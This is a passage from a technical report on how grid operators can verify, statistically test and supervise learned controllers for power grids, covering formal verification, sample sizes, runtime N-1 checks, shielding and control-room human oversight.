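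An exact analysis tracks how the neurons depend on each other. If $x$ is at most 0.5, then $2x - 1$ is at most zero, so $a$ is zero and the voltage is at most 1.03, reached at $x = 0$. If $x$ is above 0.5, $b$ is zero and the voltage is at most 1.04, reached at $x = 1$. The two neurons are never positive together, so the maximum is 1.04 and the limit holds for every load in the range, including those nobody tested.

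The proof split the problem into two cases. Each neuron of this type can double the number of cases, so a network with 750 of them could need $2^{750}$. Verification programs avoid most of these splits with a method called branch and bound. They replace each bend in the network with straight lines above and below it, which gives a quick bound, and split a case only where the bound is too loose to decide it. A program with a time limit can return three answers: proved, disproved by a counterexample, or unknown.

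Giraud and colleagues applied this to networks that predict optimal power flow, the cheapest way to run the generators within the grid's limits. The largest grid had 793 buses, and the network that predicted its voltages had three layers of 250 neurons. They trained one version normally and another with an extra penalty on the worst violation that a quick bound could not rule out. Then they compared the worst voltage violation found in 5,000 test scenarios with the worst that branch and bound could not rule out.

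| Voltage network, 793 buses | Worst in 5,000 tests | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.01 | 53.0 |
| Training with the penalty | 0.05 | 0.35 |

All values are fractions of the nominal voltage. A bound of 53 is meaningless in practice, since no grid runs at 53 times its nominal voltage. The penalty reduced the bound to 0.35, but on a 110 kV grid this would still allow a violation of 38.5 kV. Giraud and colleagues say they verified all the operational constraints, meaning that they certified an upper bound on the violation of each, not that every bound was zero. They proved zero line-flow violations on the smallest grid, which has 57 buses.

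The penalised network also did slightly worse in the sampled tests, so the fall from 53 to 0.35 may be due as much to the network being easier to analyse as to it behaving better. The true worst case for the penalised network is between 0.05 and 0.35, and more computing time might narrow that range.

These networks also have an easier task than a learned controller. Each takes one snapshot of the loads and returns one answer, whereas a controller's action changes the state it will see next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) concludes that correctness depends on this repeated interaction, so proving a property of the network alone is not enough. For example, a controller could keep every set-point within its limit and still swing the voltage up and down every five minutes. Verifying the grid together with its controller is at an earlier stage. *Power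 System CBFs* (2026) reports that researchers have verified the behaviour of a 30-bus grid without simplifying the model, but the studies it reviews cover grids with no active control or only passive control, and none includes a real-time safety filter.

Formal verification is therefore ready for small components with clear limits, and grid operators should use it there. It can't yet replace testing for a controller that runs a large grid. Even a complete proof would cover only the specified model and input range.

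### What the simulator leaves out

A controller that passes all these tests can still perform worse on the real grid. Fuxjäger and colleagues expect smaller savings there than in their simulation, partly because control-room staff avoid switching actions with little benefit.

Some of the difference comes from errors in the grid model. The capacity of a real line depends on wind and air temperature, and the recorded resistance of an old cable may be wrong. The model can also allow actions that are impossible on a real grid. *RL2Grid* points out that grid operators can't connect every element to every busbar, although the simulator allows it, so a controller may rely on a layout that nobody can build. Testers can reduce the problem by removing impossible actions and by varying uncertain values, such as line capacities, from one episode to the next.

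The simulator also gives the controller complete and correct data about the grid. In a control room, a measurement may be missing just when a substation has a problem. Zetto and colleagues found that their controller did slightly better when it received only the line loads than when it received all the data. Having fewer inputs means that fewer can go missing, but the controller still needs all the line loads, so testers should remove some of them and see how well it performs.

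In Grid2Op, a controller's action takes effect in the same step as the observation it is based on, so a threshold that works in the simulator can be too late in practice. Suppose a controller acts when a line's loading reaches 95 per cent, and the loading is rising by 3 percentage points every five minutes. If measurement, calculation and a control-room operator's approval together take ten minutes, the loading will be 101 per cent when the action arrives. Testers can easily check for this problem by delaying every simulated action by one or two steps.

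Other people's actions are the hardest thing to simulate. In the simulator, nobody else changes the grid, and every permitted action goes ahead. In reality, staff switch lines themselves, neighbouring grid operators change their flows, and a repair crew may be working in a substation that the controller is set to reconfigure. Control-room operators also reject proposals. If a plan needs three switching steps and the operator accepts the first but refuses the second, the grid may be left in a worse layout than it started with. Testers can imitate this by refusing some proposals at random, but real operators are most likely to refuse proposals that look strange, which may be either serious mistakes or good solutions that nobody else would have found.

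## What must a controller show before it goes live under supervision?

After the offline tests, the grid operator must decide whether to allow the frozen controller into the control room. Few criteria for this decision have been published, and most of them come from Stiasny and colleagues. Vogt and colleagues also have criteria, but the open summary of their paper does not include them. The remaining entries in the table are this report's synthesis.

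| Criterion | Effect | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The controller meets every requirement on held-out tests | Permits | Stiasny and colleagues; Cremer and colleagues for separating evaluation from development |
| It does no worse than the existing method in any class of situation | Permits | Stiasny and colleagues for the benchmark; author's synthesis for judging each class |
| It answers in time on the control-room computer | Permits | Author's synthesis |
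| Staff have rehearsed the fallback | Permits | Stiasny and colleagues for the fallback; author's synthesis for the rehearsal |
| Staff have the training to judge its proposals | Permits | Stiasny and colleagues |
| It took an unsafe action that nobody can explain | Forbids | Author's synthesis |
| The test counts scenarios from outside the operating domain | Forbids | Author's synthesis |
| Somebody loosened a requirement without a new risk assessment | Forbids | Stiasny and colleagues |

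The controller has to meet all five permitting criteria and violate none of the prohibitions. Cremer and colleagues offer some support for judging it separately on each class of situation, since they name uneven accuracy as a possible reason to send a project back to early research.

The rule about unexplained actions needs a workable definition of "explained", since nobody can fully explain a neural network. A failure should count as explained if the team can reproduce it and correctly predict which similar states will cause it again. The grid operator can then exclude those states from the operating domain, redo the risk assessment and test again on new scenarios. Without an explanation, the team can't tell whether one failure in 5,000 scenarios is a freak event or the only visible case of a problem that the test set barely covers.

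Scenarios from outside the domain make the evidence look stronger than it is. The hypothetical voltage controller must take no action when load is below 200 MW, so it passes any such scenario by doing nothing. If 600 of 2,995 scenarios had loads that low, only 2,395 would count, and a run with no failures would support a maximum failure rate of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Testers should also look for any way a set-point could reach the grid without passing the runtime check. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, issued in December 2025 by the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, names safety-process bypasses as a risk.

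A supplier may refuse to reveal how its controller works. The grid operator can still test it by sending it states, recording its actions and counting failures, as *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) does with controllers for simulated robots. But if the controller runs on the supplier's server, the grid operator can't be sure that the model it tested is the one now in use, so it should insist on a local copy.

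### How many tests are enough

The profile for the voltage controller permits unsafe set-points in at most 1 of 1,000 independent scenarios, at 95 per cent confidence. Suppose a controller's true failure probability is $p$. It passes one test with probability $1-p$ and $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The grid operator wants a controller this bad to get through with a probability of at most $\alpha$, here 5 per cent:

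$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The inequality reverses because $\ln(1-p)$ is negative. For $p = 0.001$ the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the controller has to pass 2,995 scenarios without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, $3/p$ is a good approximation to the required number. *ProbTest* (2025), which describes a testing tool for programs that involve chance, uses the same sample sizes, running trained agents 299 or 2,995 times depending on the failure rate the tool has to detect.

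If the rule permits one failure, the grid operator has to add the probability of exactly one:

$$(1-p)^n + n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} \le \alpha$$

| Permitted failure rate | Scenarios, no failure | Scenarios, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,440 |

The larger test permits one failure, but it is just as hard for a bad controller to pass, and a good controller is much less likely to fail it. A controller that fails once in 10,000 scenarios, a tenth of the rate the profile allows, has a 26 per cent chance of failing the test with 2,995 scenarios and about an 8 per cent chance of failing the one with 4,740.

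The grid operator must choose between the two tests before running any scenarios. Suppose it runs 2,995 scenarios, sees one failure and only then decides to continue to 4,740. A controller exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

GS and colleagues show why the observed failure rate alone isn't enough. They ran each controller for 10,000 episodes and accepted it only if the upper confidence limit on its failure rate was at most 5 per cent. They rejected one controller for a simulated car that failed in 4.6 per cent of episodes because its upper confidence limit was 5.1 per cent. Only two of the 12 controllers passed, partly because they counted an episode as a failure if the controller broke a safety limit or didn't complete its task. One of the rejected controllers failed at its task in 1.5 per cent of episodes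 but broke the safety limit in 99.8 per cent.

The 95 per cent is how often the test would catch a bad controller, not the probability that the controller is safe. To get a probability of safety, the grid operator has to state what it believed before testing. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) takes this Bayesian approach for autonomous landing systems. With a prior that treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 2,994 clean scenarios are enough, so the choice of approach hardly changes the number required. A more optimistic prior reduces the number, but the developer is the one most inclined to supply it, and the grid operator would have to defend it.

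### Why two weeks of data are not enough

Two weeks of five-minute records contain 4,032 grid states, which seems to satisfy the formula easily. Now suppose that a controller copes with ordinary weeks, but that in one week out of 50 the weather and the maintenance plan combine badly and a tenth of its proposals are unsafe. Its overall failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{500}$$

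or twice the limit. Two randomly chosen weeks are both ordinary with probability $0.98^2 \approx 0.96$. The controller therefore passes 96 per cent of the time, where the formula promised at most 5. Like the 288 states of a single day, the 4,032 states are not independent, and they contain little more information than two separate tests.

Taking a single state from each week would remove most of this dependence, but collecting 2,995 states that way would take more than 57 years. Grid operators therefore have to simulate most of the scenarios. For each episode, GS and colleagues restart the simulator from a newly drawn state and redraw all the random disturbances, which makes the episodes independent.

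Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, needed about 3 seconds for a full N-1 check of a 300-bus grid on a workstation. At that speed, 29,956 scenarios would take about 25 hours. But running more scenarios can't reveal an error in the grid model they all use.

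### Rare states need their own tests

If storms make up 1 per cent of grid states, a random sample of 2,995 scenarios contains about 30 storms. Suppose the controller passes them all. Solving the formula for $p$ gives

$$1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

so the test can't rule out a controller that fails in nearly one storm in ten. The overall limit of 1 in 1,000 may still hold, because storms are rare, but that won't comfort anyone in the control room during one.

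The grid operator can instead treat storms as a separate stratum, a class with its own sample and its own limit. Suppose it permits a failure in 1 of 100 storms. It now runs two tests, either of which could go wrong by chance, so it gives each an error of 2.5 per cent to keep the total at 5. The controller then has to pass 368 storm scenarios and 4,056 calm ones. The calm test limits the failure rate in calm states to about 0.000909, and the overall limit is

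$$0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.000909 \approx 0.001$$

This takes about 50% more scenarios than the simple test, and it also gives the grid operator a limit for storms. If storms later become five times as common, the operator can recalculate the sum with the new share of storms, without testing again. The result is 0.00136, so the evidence no longer supports 1 in 1,000.

Weighted sampling is an alternative when states don't fall neatly into classes. Testers draw difficult states more often than they occur in practice and give each a smaller weight in the average. A storm drawn ten times as often as it occurs counts a tenth as much. The zero-failure formula doesn't apply to a weighted average, so testers need another error bound. If they misjudge a state as unimportant and rarely draw it, it gets a large weight, and one failure in that state can change the estimate greatly.

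Searching for failures is a different task from estimating how often they occur. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026), a study of controllers for industrial plants, searches near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions but calibrates on fresh scenarios in fixed proportions, 70 per cent ordinary and 30 per cent stressed. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) maps the failures of a vehicle controller by testing every combination of several conditions that the developers never varied. Such a map gives no failure rate, because the combinations aren't equally likely in practice, but it is a good way to identify the strata a grid operator needs.

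### A test set works only once

Suppose a controller with a true failure rate of 2 in 1,000 fails six of the 2,995 test scenarios. The developers add those six to the training data, retrain the controller and run the same test again. It now passes every scenario. If it has learned only to handle those six states, its failure rate on new ones is still about 2 in 1,000, even though the formula appears to put it below 1 in 1,000. The formula's derivation assumes that the test scenarios had no influence on the controller, which is no longer true after the retraining.

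This conflicts with the rule about unexplained actions. The developers have to see a scenario to explain a failure in it, and once they have seen it, they can train on it. The grid operator should then treat the whole set of scenarios as used and draw a new one.

Even with fresh scenarios, a controller can pass by luck. One exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing each attempt and a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the permitted 5 per cent error among them. With five attempts, each gets 1 per cent, and the number of clean scenarios needed per attempt rises from 2,995 to 4,603. GS and colleagues make the same correction when they test one controller under nine levels of noise and want all nine results to hold simultaneously.

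### Accepting some outputs and referring the rest

A grid operator can accept a program's output when a quick score indicates that it is safe, and refer it to a slower check or a person otherwise. The difficulty is choosing a score threshold that keeps errors among the accepted outputs below a stated bound.

Manoharan, at the American research institute EPRI, applies this idea to the N-1 check of a controller's proposed operating point. A full power-flow calculation for each outage is accurate but slow, and the faster linear estimate can be badly wrong on a stressed grid.

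The method first uses the linear estimate to give every possible outage a danger score. It then runs the full calculation on a random sample of outages. Starting with the lowest threshold, it uses the sampled outages that score below the threshold to compute an upper confidence limit on the share that cause an overload. If this limit is within a chosen maximum, the method raises the threshold and repeats the test. It stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the previous one. The method runs the full calculation on every outage above the final threshold and skips the unsampled ones below it.

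The zero-failure formula gives the smallest useful sample. For a budget of 15 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, 15 sampled outages without an overload are enough. Manoharan's program chooses among eight sample sizes after the results are known, so it must divide the permitted error by eight, which raises the minimum to 27.

The scores affect only how much work the program saves. If they are poor, the sample shows this and the program runs more full calculations. A threshold set from past data has no such protection against distribution shift. The table gives Manoharan's results for a 1,354-bus model of the European grid after a shift to more stressed conditions, with a budget of 15 per cent.

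| Screening method | Skipped outages that cause an overload | Outages fully calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate alone | 33.5% | 1% |
| Linear estimate with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold set from past data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Full calculation for the highest scores only | 6.8% | 47% |
| Threshold set from a fresh random sample | 1.1% | 47% |

Updating the old threshold as results came in didn't solve the problem either. In the stressed state, 97 per cent of the dangerous outages had a score that predicted no overload, so no threshold could separate them from the safe ones.

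Across three test grids, the method avoided 29 to 75 per cent of the full calculations. The savings shrank when Manoharan replaced a cautious dispatch rule with a program that minimised cost and ignored N-1 security. Under the new program, the share of outages that would cause an overload rose from 30 to 61 per cent. The method kept that share at 4.3 per cent among the outages it skipped, but only by calculating 84 per cent of all outages. The new program was a conventional optimiser, and nobody has yet tried the method with a trained controller.

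The bound is also much weaker than N-1 security. Among 1,000 outages that the program may skip, a budget of 15 per cent permits 150 dangerous ones, while the N-1 rule permits none. With a budget of 1 per cent, the program had to calculate every outage on the two smaller grids and 76 per cent on the largest. Manoharan therefore presents the method as a way to set priorities, not as a replacement for a complete check where the rules require one. There is little reason to accept the weaker bound on a grid small enough to check completely in a few seconds.

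The guarantee requires a random sample of outages, so it fails if staff choose which ones to calculate. It covers line overloads but not voltage limits or oscillations, and it assumes the full power-flow calculation is correct. It also applies to each decision separately, so with a decision every five minutes, 90 per cent confidence permits about 29 of the day's 288 decisions to exceed the budget. None did in nearly 396,000 tests with samples from single operating points, though these tests reused many of the same grid states.

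Jang and colleagues use a related rule to approve a whole controller. They train a program to predict a controller's risk of failure, then set a safety margin based on the program's errors on about 500 other controllers whose performance they know. If the predicted risk plus the margin is at most 5 per cent, the controller may go live. If the predicted risk alone is above 5 per cent, they reject the controller. Otherwise they abstain and leave the plant to a conventional controller. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4 per cent of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative.

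That figure rose to 7.2 per cent when conditions differed from the agreed ones by 10 per cent, and to 19.4 per cent when they differed by 30 per cent. Correlation between successive measurements also caused errors. The method assumes that the new controller resembles the 500 used for calibration, but a grid operator that buys one product from one supplier has no such collection. For a single controller, the direct test with 2,995 scenarios is simpler and requires fewer assumptions.

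### Better than the present method, or good enough?

An absolute limit can keep a worse method in service. If the current way of choosing set-points is unsafe in 4 of 1,000 scenarios and a new controller is unsafe in 2, rejecting the controller because the profile allows only 1 leaves the grid less safe than it could be. Using the existing method as the benchmark avoids this. It also makes the result depend less on which scenarios are chosen, because both methods can be tested on the same ones and an unusually easy set helps both.

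Suppose the existing method fails in 40 of 10,000 scenarios and the controller fails in 25, including 10 in which both fail. Those 10 can't be used to tell which is better, which leaves 30 scenarios in which only the existing method fails and 15 in which only the controller does. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the controller would occur by chance in about 2 per cent of tests, so the improvement is probably real.

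But the 15 new failures may matter more than the 30 that disappeared. Staff know where the existing method tends to fail and have learned to watch for it, but they have no such experience with the controller. If 12 of the 15 new failures occur during storms, when the existing method rarely failed, the grid operator has exchanged many manageable errors for a few that occur when failures are especially harmful. This is why the controller must do no worse in *any* class of situation.

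It is hard to test whether a controller is no worse than the old method in any class of scenarios. In a class with 30 scenarios, a controller can be much worse without the difference being statistically significant, so "no significant difference" is an easy standard to meet with a small sample. The grid operator should state the largest drop in performance it would accept in each class and require evidence that the true drop is smaller. With 20 classes, the operator also has to allow for chance, because a good controller will probably look worse in at least one of them.

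Comparing a learned controller with the existing method is even harder when a person does the job now. A program can work through 10,000 scenarios overnight, while a control-room operator might manage a few dozen in a training simulator, and knows that it is an exercise.

When the controller and the existing method fail in different scenarios, running them side by side can also help, because a disagreement between them can alert the control-room operator. The benefit is limited because states that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other. In the example above, the two methods failed together in 10 of 10,000 scenarios, compared with an expected 0.1 or so if their failures were independent.

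A controller should meet an absolute limit on errors that could damage equipment or start a cascading failure, however badly the present method performs. For energy losses, switching wear and minor violations that staff can correct, it only needs to do better than the present method.

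## How does supervised operation on the live grid work?

A controller that has passed its offline tests has no influence on the live grid at first. The usual order is shadow operation, then advisory operation, then closed-loop operation within narrow limits. The model stays frozen throughout, and only the use of its output changes.

| Mode | Data that reach the controller | Who acts | What the grid operator logs | What the mode can answer |
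|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Live measurements and forecasts | Control-room operators, who don't see the output | Inputs, proposals, response times and what the staff did | Does the controller cope with live data, and would its proposals pass the runtime check? |
| Advisory | The same, including the grid's response to accepted proposals | A control-room operator decides on each proposal | Also decisions, reasons for refusals, and predicted and measured line loadings | Do staff find the advice useful, and does the grid respond as calculated? |
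| Limited closed loop | The same, including the response to all its own actions | The controller, while a control-room operator watches | Also every action, stop and reversal | What happens when its actions follow one another? |

### What shadow operation cannot show

Shadow operation is safe as long as the controller's connection can only read data. It tests the controller under conditions that are hard to imitate offline, such as a data format that changes overnight after a software update. The staff shouldn't see the controller's proposals, because some would follow them, and the controller would then seem to agree with the staff more often than it really does.

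The main limit of shadow operation is that the grid never responds to the controller's proposals. For example, a controller might plan to relieve a line in two moves, opening coupler A at 14:00 and coupler B at 14:05. The staff solve the problem another way and leave both couplers closed. At 14:05 A is still closed, so the controller may well propose opening it again. The log could end up with many proposals to open A and none to open B. If opening B after A would black out a town, months of shadow operation might not reveal it.

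When staff take the action that the controller proposed, the next measurements show its effect. But these are mostly familiar actions, which are the least useful to test. To test the proposals that staff don't follow, the grid operator can copy the live state into a simulator and let the controller act there. The simulated grid responds to the controller's actions, but only as its model predicts. FAU's *GridAssist*, a project on assistance systems for distribution grids, uses a related set-up. Its researchers reconstruct disturbances from field data, simulate them in real time and connect the assistance systems through standard control-centre protocols.

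### From advice to limited authority

In advisory operation, the grid responds to the proposals that staff accept. The log should record the line loadings the power-flow calculation predicted and the loadings the meters showed afterwards. If the calculation repeatedly predicts 88 per cent and the meters show 95, the grid model is probably wrong, and so is the runtime check that relies on it.

Supervised operation also shows the effects of sequences of actions, but only sequences that staff approve at every step, so the strangest proposals stay untested. Recording the reason for each refusal helps, because "too many switching steps" and "I don't believe the forecast" need different fixes.

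Closed-loop operation removes this filter, so the best protection is a tight limit on what the controller may do. The grid operator could let the hypothetical voltage controller change a set-point by at most 0.5 kV every five minutes, and never by more than 1 kV from the value a person last approved. If that value is 112 kV and the controller always raises it, the set-point reaches 113 kV after ten minutes and stops there. Both limits are necessary, because without the second, steps of 0.5 kV could add up to 6 kV in an hour.

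These limits hold even if nobody is watching, which matters on a power grid. The sociologist Charles Perrow considered power grids a prime example of tight coupling, in which events follow each other too quickly for people to step in. Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025), who draw on Perrow in *Organising AI for safety*, add that AI might loosen this coupling by adapting to changes, but only within the bounds of its training data.

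Switching can't be limited to small changes the way voltage set-points can. A breaker is either open or closed, and opening one coupler can redirect a lot of power. Voltage set-points are therefore a better place to start closed-loop operation than grid topology, even though much of the research on learned controllers concerns topology.

### The runtime check, step by step

A runtime check should examine every proposal in all three modes. In shadow operation, the grid operator only records the result.

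1. The controller sends a proposal, together with the time of the measurements behind it.
2. The check confirms that the measurements are recent and complete, that the grid is inside the operating domain, and that the equipment is free to switch.
3. It applies the action to a model of the present grid and calculates the power flow.
4. It removes each line, transformer and generator in turn and repeats the calculation, which is the N-1 test.
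5. If every result is within the limits, it accepts the proposal. Otherwise it looks for a similar action that passes, or refuses.
6. After a refusal, the fallback takes over.
7. Just before an accepted action is due, the check repeats the calculations with the newest measurements, because someone may have switched another line in the meantime.

Suppose three lines with a limit of 70 MW each supply a town that uses 120 MW. One carries 72 MW and the others carry 24 MW each. The controller proposes switching off the overloaded line. The other two, which are identical, would then carry 60 MW each, so the proposal passes step 3. But if one of them failed, the last line would have to carry all 120 MW, so the proposal fails step 4. A new substation layout that put 40 MW on each line would pass both steps, because if any line failed, the other two would carry 60 MW each.

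Replacing a bad proposal keeps the controller useful, but it creates an action that neither the trained model nor a person chose. Staff should be able to see when this has happened. Even a replacement that differs from the proposal by only one switch can affect the grid very differently.

Refusing a proposal is safe only if doing nothing is safe, which is not the case when a line is carrying 72 MW against a limit of 70 MW. The check should therefore also test doing nothing, and raise an alarm if that option fails.

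A strict check can also block a good emergency action. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, describes an incident in a TenneT control room. A line's loading rose to 110 per cent and then to 120. The senior operator tried two switching options in a simulation, and neither was enough. He then isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but gave up N-1 security, and ordered redispatch from two producers as a lasting remedy. A check that always required N-1 security would have blocked his temporary solution. It makes sense to let people, not the controller, decide when to waive the rule.

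### A simulated test of shielding

A shield is a runtime check that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested one in the simulator Grid2Op. The controller's upper layer, a neural network, makes broad decisions, such as changing the topology, and the lower layer checks whether the grid can carry them out. The network learns nothing about the shield during training.

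Before each action, the shield simulates the next step. According to the appendix, it vetoes any action that would load a line above 98 per cent and does nothing instead. The main text describes a more ambitious version that searches for the safe action with the fewest changes from the proposal:

$$P(s,\tilde a)=\arg\min_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert_0$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the proposed action, $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of actions that pass in state $s$, and the expression on the right is the number of controls on which two actions differ. It is unclear which version produced the results.

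Malik trained the controllers on a 14-bus grid and then forced a line out of service. The table gives averages over 20 episodes, each lasting at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours of grid time.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Single network with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two layers with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

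The shield tripled the single network's survival, but lines still reached an average peak of 114 per cent, probably because the shield can only block harmful actions. After an outage, doing nothing may leave a line overloaded. The two-layer controller needed its shield only about once in 800 steps, so the shield probably doesn't explain most of that controller's advantage. The outage test didn't include a two-layer controller without a shield, which would have helped to show how much the shield contributed.

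Malik also ran the controllers on grids they had not trained on. On one, the two-layer controller with a shield survived 190 steps on average, with a peak loading of 84 per cent. On a larger grid from a 2021 competition, all four versions survived every step. Peak loading there was 88 per cent for the single network without a shield and 87 per cent for the full system, which had 12.4 vetoes per episode. Malik concludes that the architecture makes controllers transfer well to new grids, but this comparison hardly supports that, because the simplest controller did almost as well.

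The paper's description of the larger grid is also inconsistent. It lists 118 buses in one place and 59 lines in another, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines. The paper still contains a drafting note about replacing the figures. The study is a useful illustration of how shielding works, but these problems are further reasons to treat it as weak evidence of shielding's effectiveness.

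The shield was also less strict than the check described above. It tested line loading without an N-1 calculation, so it would have accepted the proposal that left two lines with 60 MW each. It used the simulator's own model to predict what the simulator would do. Malik acknowledges that on a real grid the shield would need a fast and reliable substitute model.

### What the check cannot catch

Errors in the grid model or the data can make the check wrong. A plant that had declared an output of 0 MW but was producing 70 MW caused the incident that Koster observed. Using the declared schedule to check a plan would have left out those 70 MW. Live measurements would have included them, but such measurements only show the grid's current state.

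Actions that each pass a check on their own can still cause problems in combination. The computation needed to check every possible sequence grows quickly with the number of steps. With 50 possible actions per step, there are $50^3 = 125{,}000$ three-step sequences, even before any N-1 calculation. It is more practical to check only the sequence the controller intends to follow, under a few different forecasts.

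A safety margin helps with small model errors. It does little about a plant that is missing from the data, and nothing about oscillations.

### What to measure

The grid operator needs the same definitions from the first day of shadow operation, or it can't compare the modes later.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with staff | Of the times when the staff or the controller wanted to act, the share in which both chose actions with a similar effect | Both can make the same mistake |
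| Acceptance rate | Share of displayed proposals that staff accept unchanged | Good advice and inattention both raise it |
| Override rate | Share of closed-loop actions that staff stop or reverse | It is also zero when nobody is watching |
| Refusals by the check | Share of proposals that the check blocks or replaces | A lenient check refuses very little |
| Response time | Time from measurement to proposal | An average hides the late answers |
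| Inputs outside the operating domain | Share of time steps in which the grid or its data lie outside the specified range | It falls if somebody widens the domain |

The definition of agreement leaves out quiet periods because counting them would give a high score to a controller that never does anything. If staff act in 5 of a day's 288 time steps, such a controller agrees with them in the other 283, or 98 per cent, but scores zero under the definition in the table.

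Proposals that expire before anyone looks at them need their own category, because counting them as refusals would make the controller's advice look worse than it is, and leaving them out would hide evidence that the control room is overworked.

Malik treats frequent vetoes as a sign that the trained policy fits the grid's limits badly. In live operation, a change in the veto rate is just as informative. The policy is frozen, so if the rate rises from 1 to 4 per cent, something else must have changed, such as the grid, the data or the check itself.

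Staff can also report what the logs don't contain. According to CORDIS, the AI4REALNET project has protocols for assessing workload, trust and user experience. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (2022) lists lack of trust, loss of autonomy and extra workload during the adjustment period among the difficulties of introducing machine learning. A survey in the first month may therefore make a tool look more tiring than it will be later.

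### The human supervisor

A control-room operator needs time to judge a proposal. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues use the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect at 14:20 and a switching action takes five minutes to arrange, the last time to decide is 14:15. A proposal that appears at 14:08 leaves the operator seven minutes to judge it. If that proposal is instead a redispatch that takes 45 minutes, the last time to decide was 13:35, so it comes too late to prevent the disconnection.

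The number of proposals also matters. The hypothetical voltage controller makes 288 a day. If each takes two minutes to judge, reviewing them all takes 9.6 hours, or 40 per cent of the hours of one post staffed around the clock. Few control rooms could spare that much time, and staff would probably start approving proposals without checking them. They would review proposals more carefully if the controller made a proposal only when it was clearly better than the present settings.

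In a review of earlier research, Koster describes two forms of over-reliance. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or they may overlook a problem because the system gave no warning. Staff see less reason to question a more accurate system. Mussi and colleagues also warn against too little trust, which leads staff to ignore good advice, and note that current decision-support systems often leave people with more monotonous monitoring.

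Loss of skill takes longer to notice. Staff who no longer search for solutions themselves get slower at it, and newcomers may never learn. This is a serious problem because the fallback is often those same people working by hand. Koster reports that the control room trains its operators internally because no outside course teaches the job, so the company couldn't easily replace lost expertise by hiring. Regular shifts without the controller would maintain the skill but make some hours less efficient.

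### Studies with control-room staff

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) examines how TenneT's staff use GridOptions, the tool that offers them several plans for relieving congestion. GridOptions finds its plans by optimisation, so it isn't strictly a learned controller, but the staff still have to judge a program's advice. All eight senior operators who use it took part, one at a time, in the control room.

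The eight participants worked through 11 small tasks. Four needed no help, two asked a question near the end, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed, and the average score for task success was 90 out of 100. Trust was lower, at 69. Three of the eight then used the tool freely on broader tasks and rated its usability at 92 and their workload at 0.

These are good results for the interface, but they provide little evidence about safety. A workload of exactly zero suggests that the tasks were easy, and the researchers had picked two of the three participants for their excellent results in the first round. More importantly, as Viebahn and colleagues point out, the test contained no poor suggestions, so it couldn't show whether anyone would notice one. Some participants occasionally skipped the last step, opening the drawing with the exact switching actions, because they already knew them.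 This is reasonable for an expert, but it would look the same as carelessness in a log.

Koster observed eight control-room operators at TenneT during two half-shifts of ordinary work and spoke with four of them. The operators formed a theory about the grid and compared several systems to test it rather than simply accepting what a program showed them, partly because they were responsible for the decision. The forecasts slowed this down because they ran only every one to three hours and didn't explain the cause of a problem.

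During a congestion event, staff concentrated on the immediate problem and sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loadings. Additional information about longer-term issues got in their way. A long explanation from a controller would therefore be least useful when its advice matters most. The observations cover one working day in one control room, so they can't show how common this is.

The most recent work, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), draws on two sessions in which senior and regional operators at TenneT explained their reasoning aloud. The paper doesn't give the number of participants. The sessions showed that as an event approaches, time pressure rises and the forecast becomes more certain, so the researchers designed a different form of human-AI cooperation for each period before the event.

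A day ahead, the control-room operator and the AI compare several weather forecasts and look for plans that would work under more than one of them. During the day, they build a set of plans in stages. For example, the operator might fix the layout of one substation and ask the AI to optimise the rest. After an unexpected outage, the operator limits the search to one region and less than five minutes, then chooses a single plan.

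Koster and colleagues present a design and a prototype interface but do not measure whether staff decide better or faster. Their distinction between day-ahead planning and real-time operation is still useful for supervision. A day ahead, people have time to examine a proposal, but the runtime check depends on an uncertain forecast. In real time, the check has much better data, but people have only minutes. Human review is therefore strongest in day-ahead planning, which makes it a good place to begin advisory operation.

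### Does human approval make a controller safe?

The argument for human approval is that operators know things that aren't in the grid model. An operator may have heard that a crew is working in a substation, or may remember that a certain plant often deviates from its schedule. Gazos and colleagues add that people can improvise, which in their view current AI can't do. The senior operator who isolated part of the grid and then found the missing 70 MW improvised and also used knowledge from outside the model.

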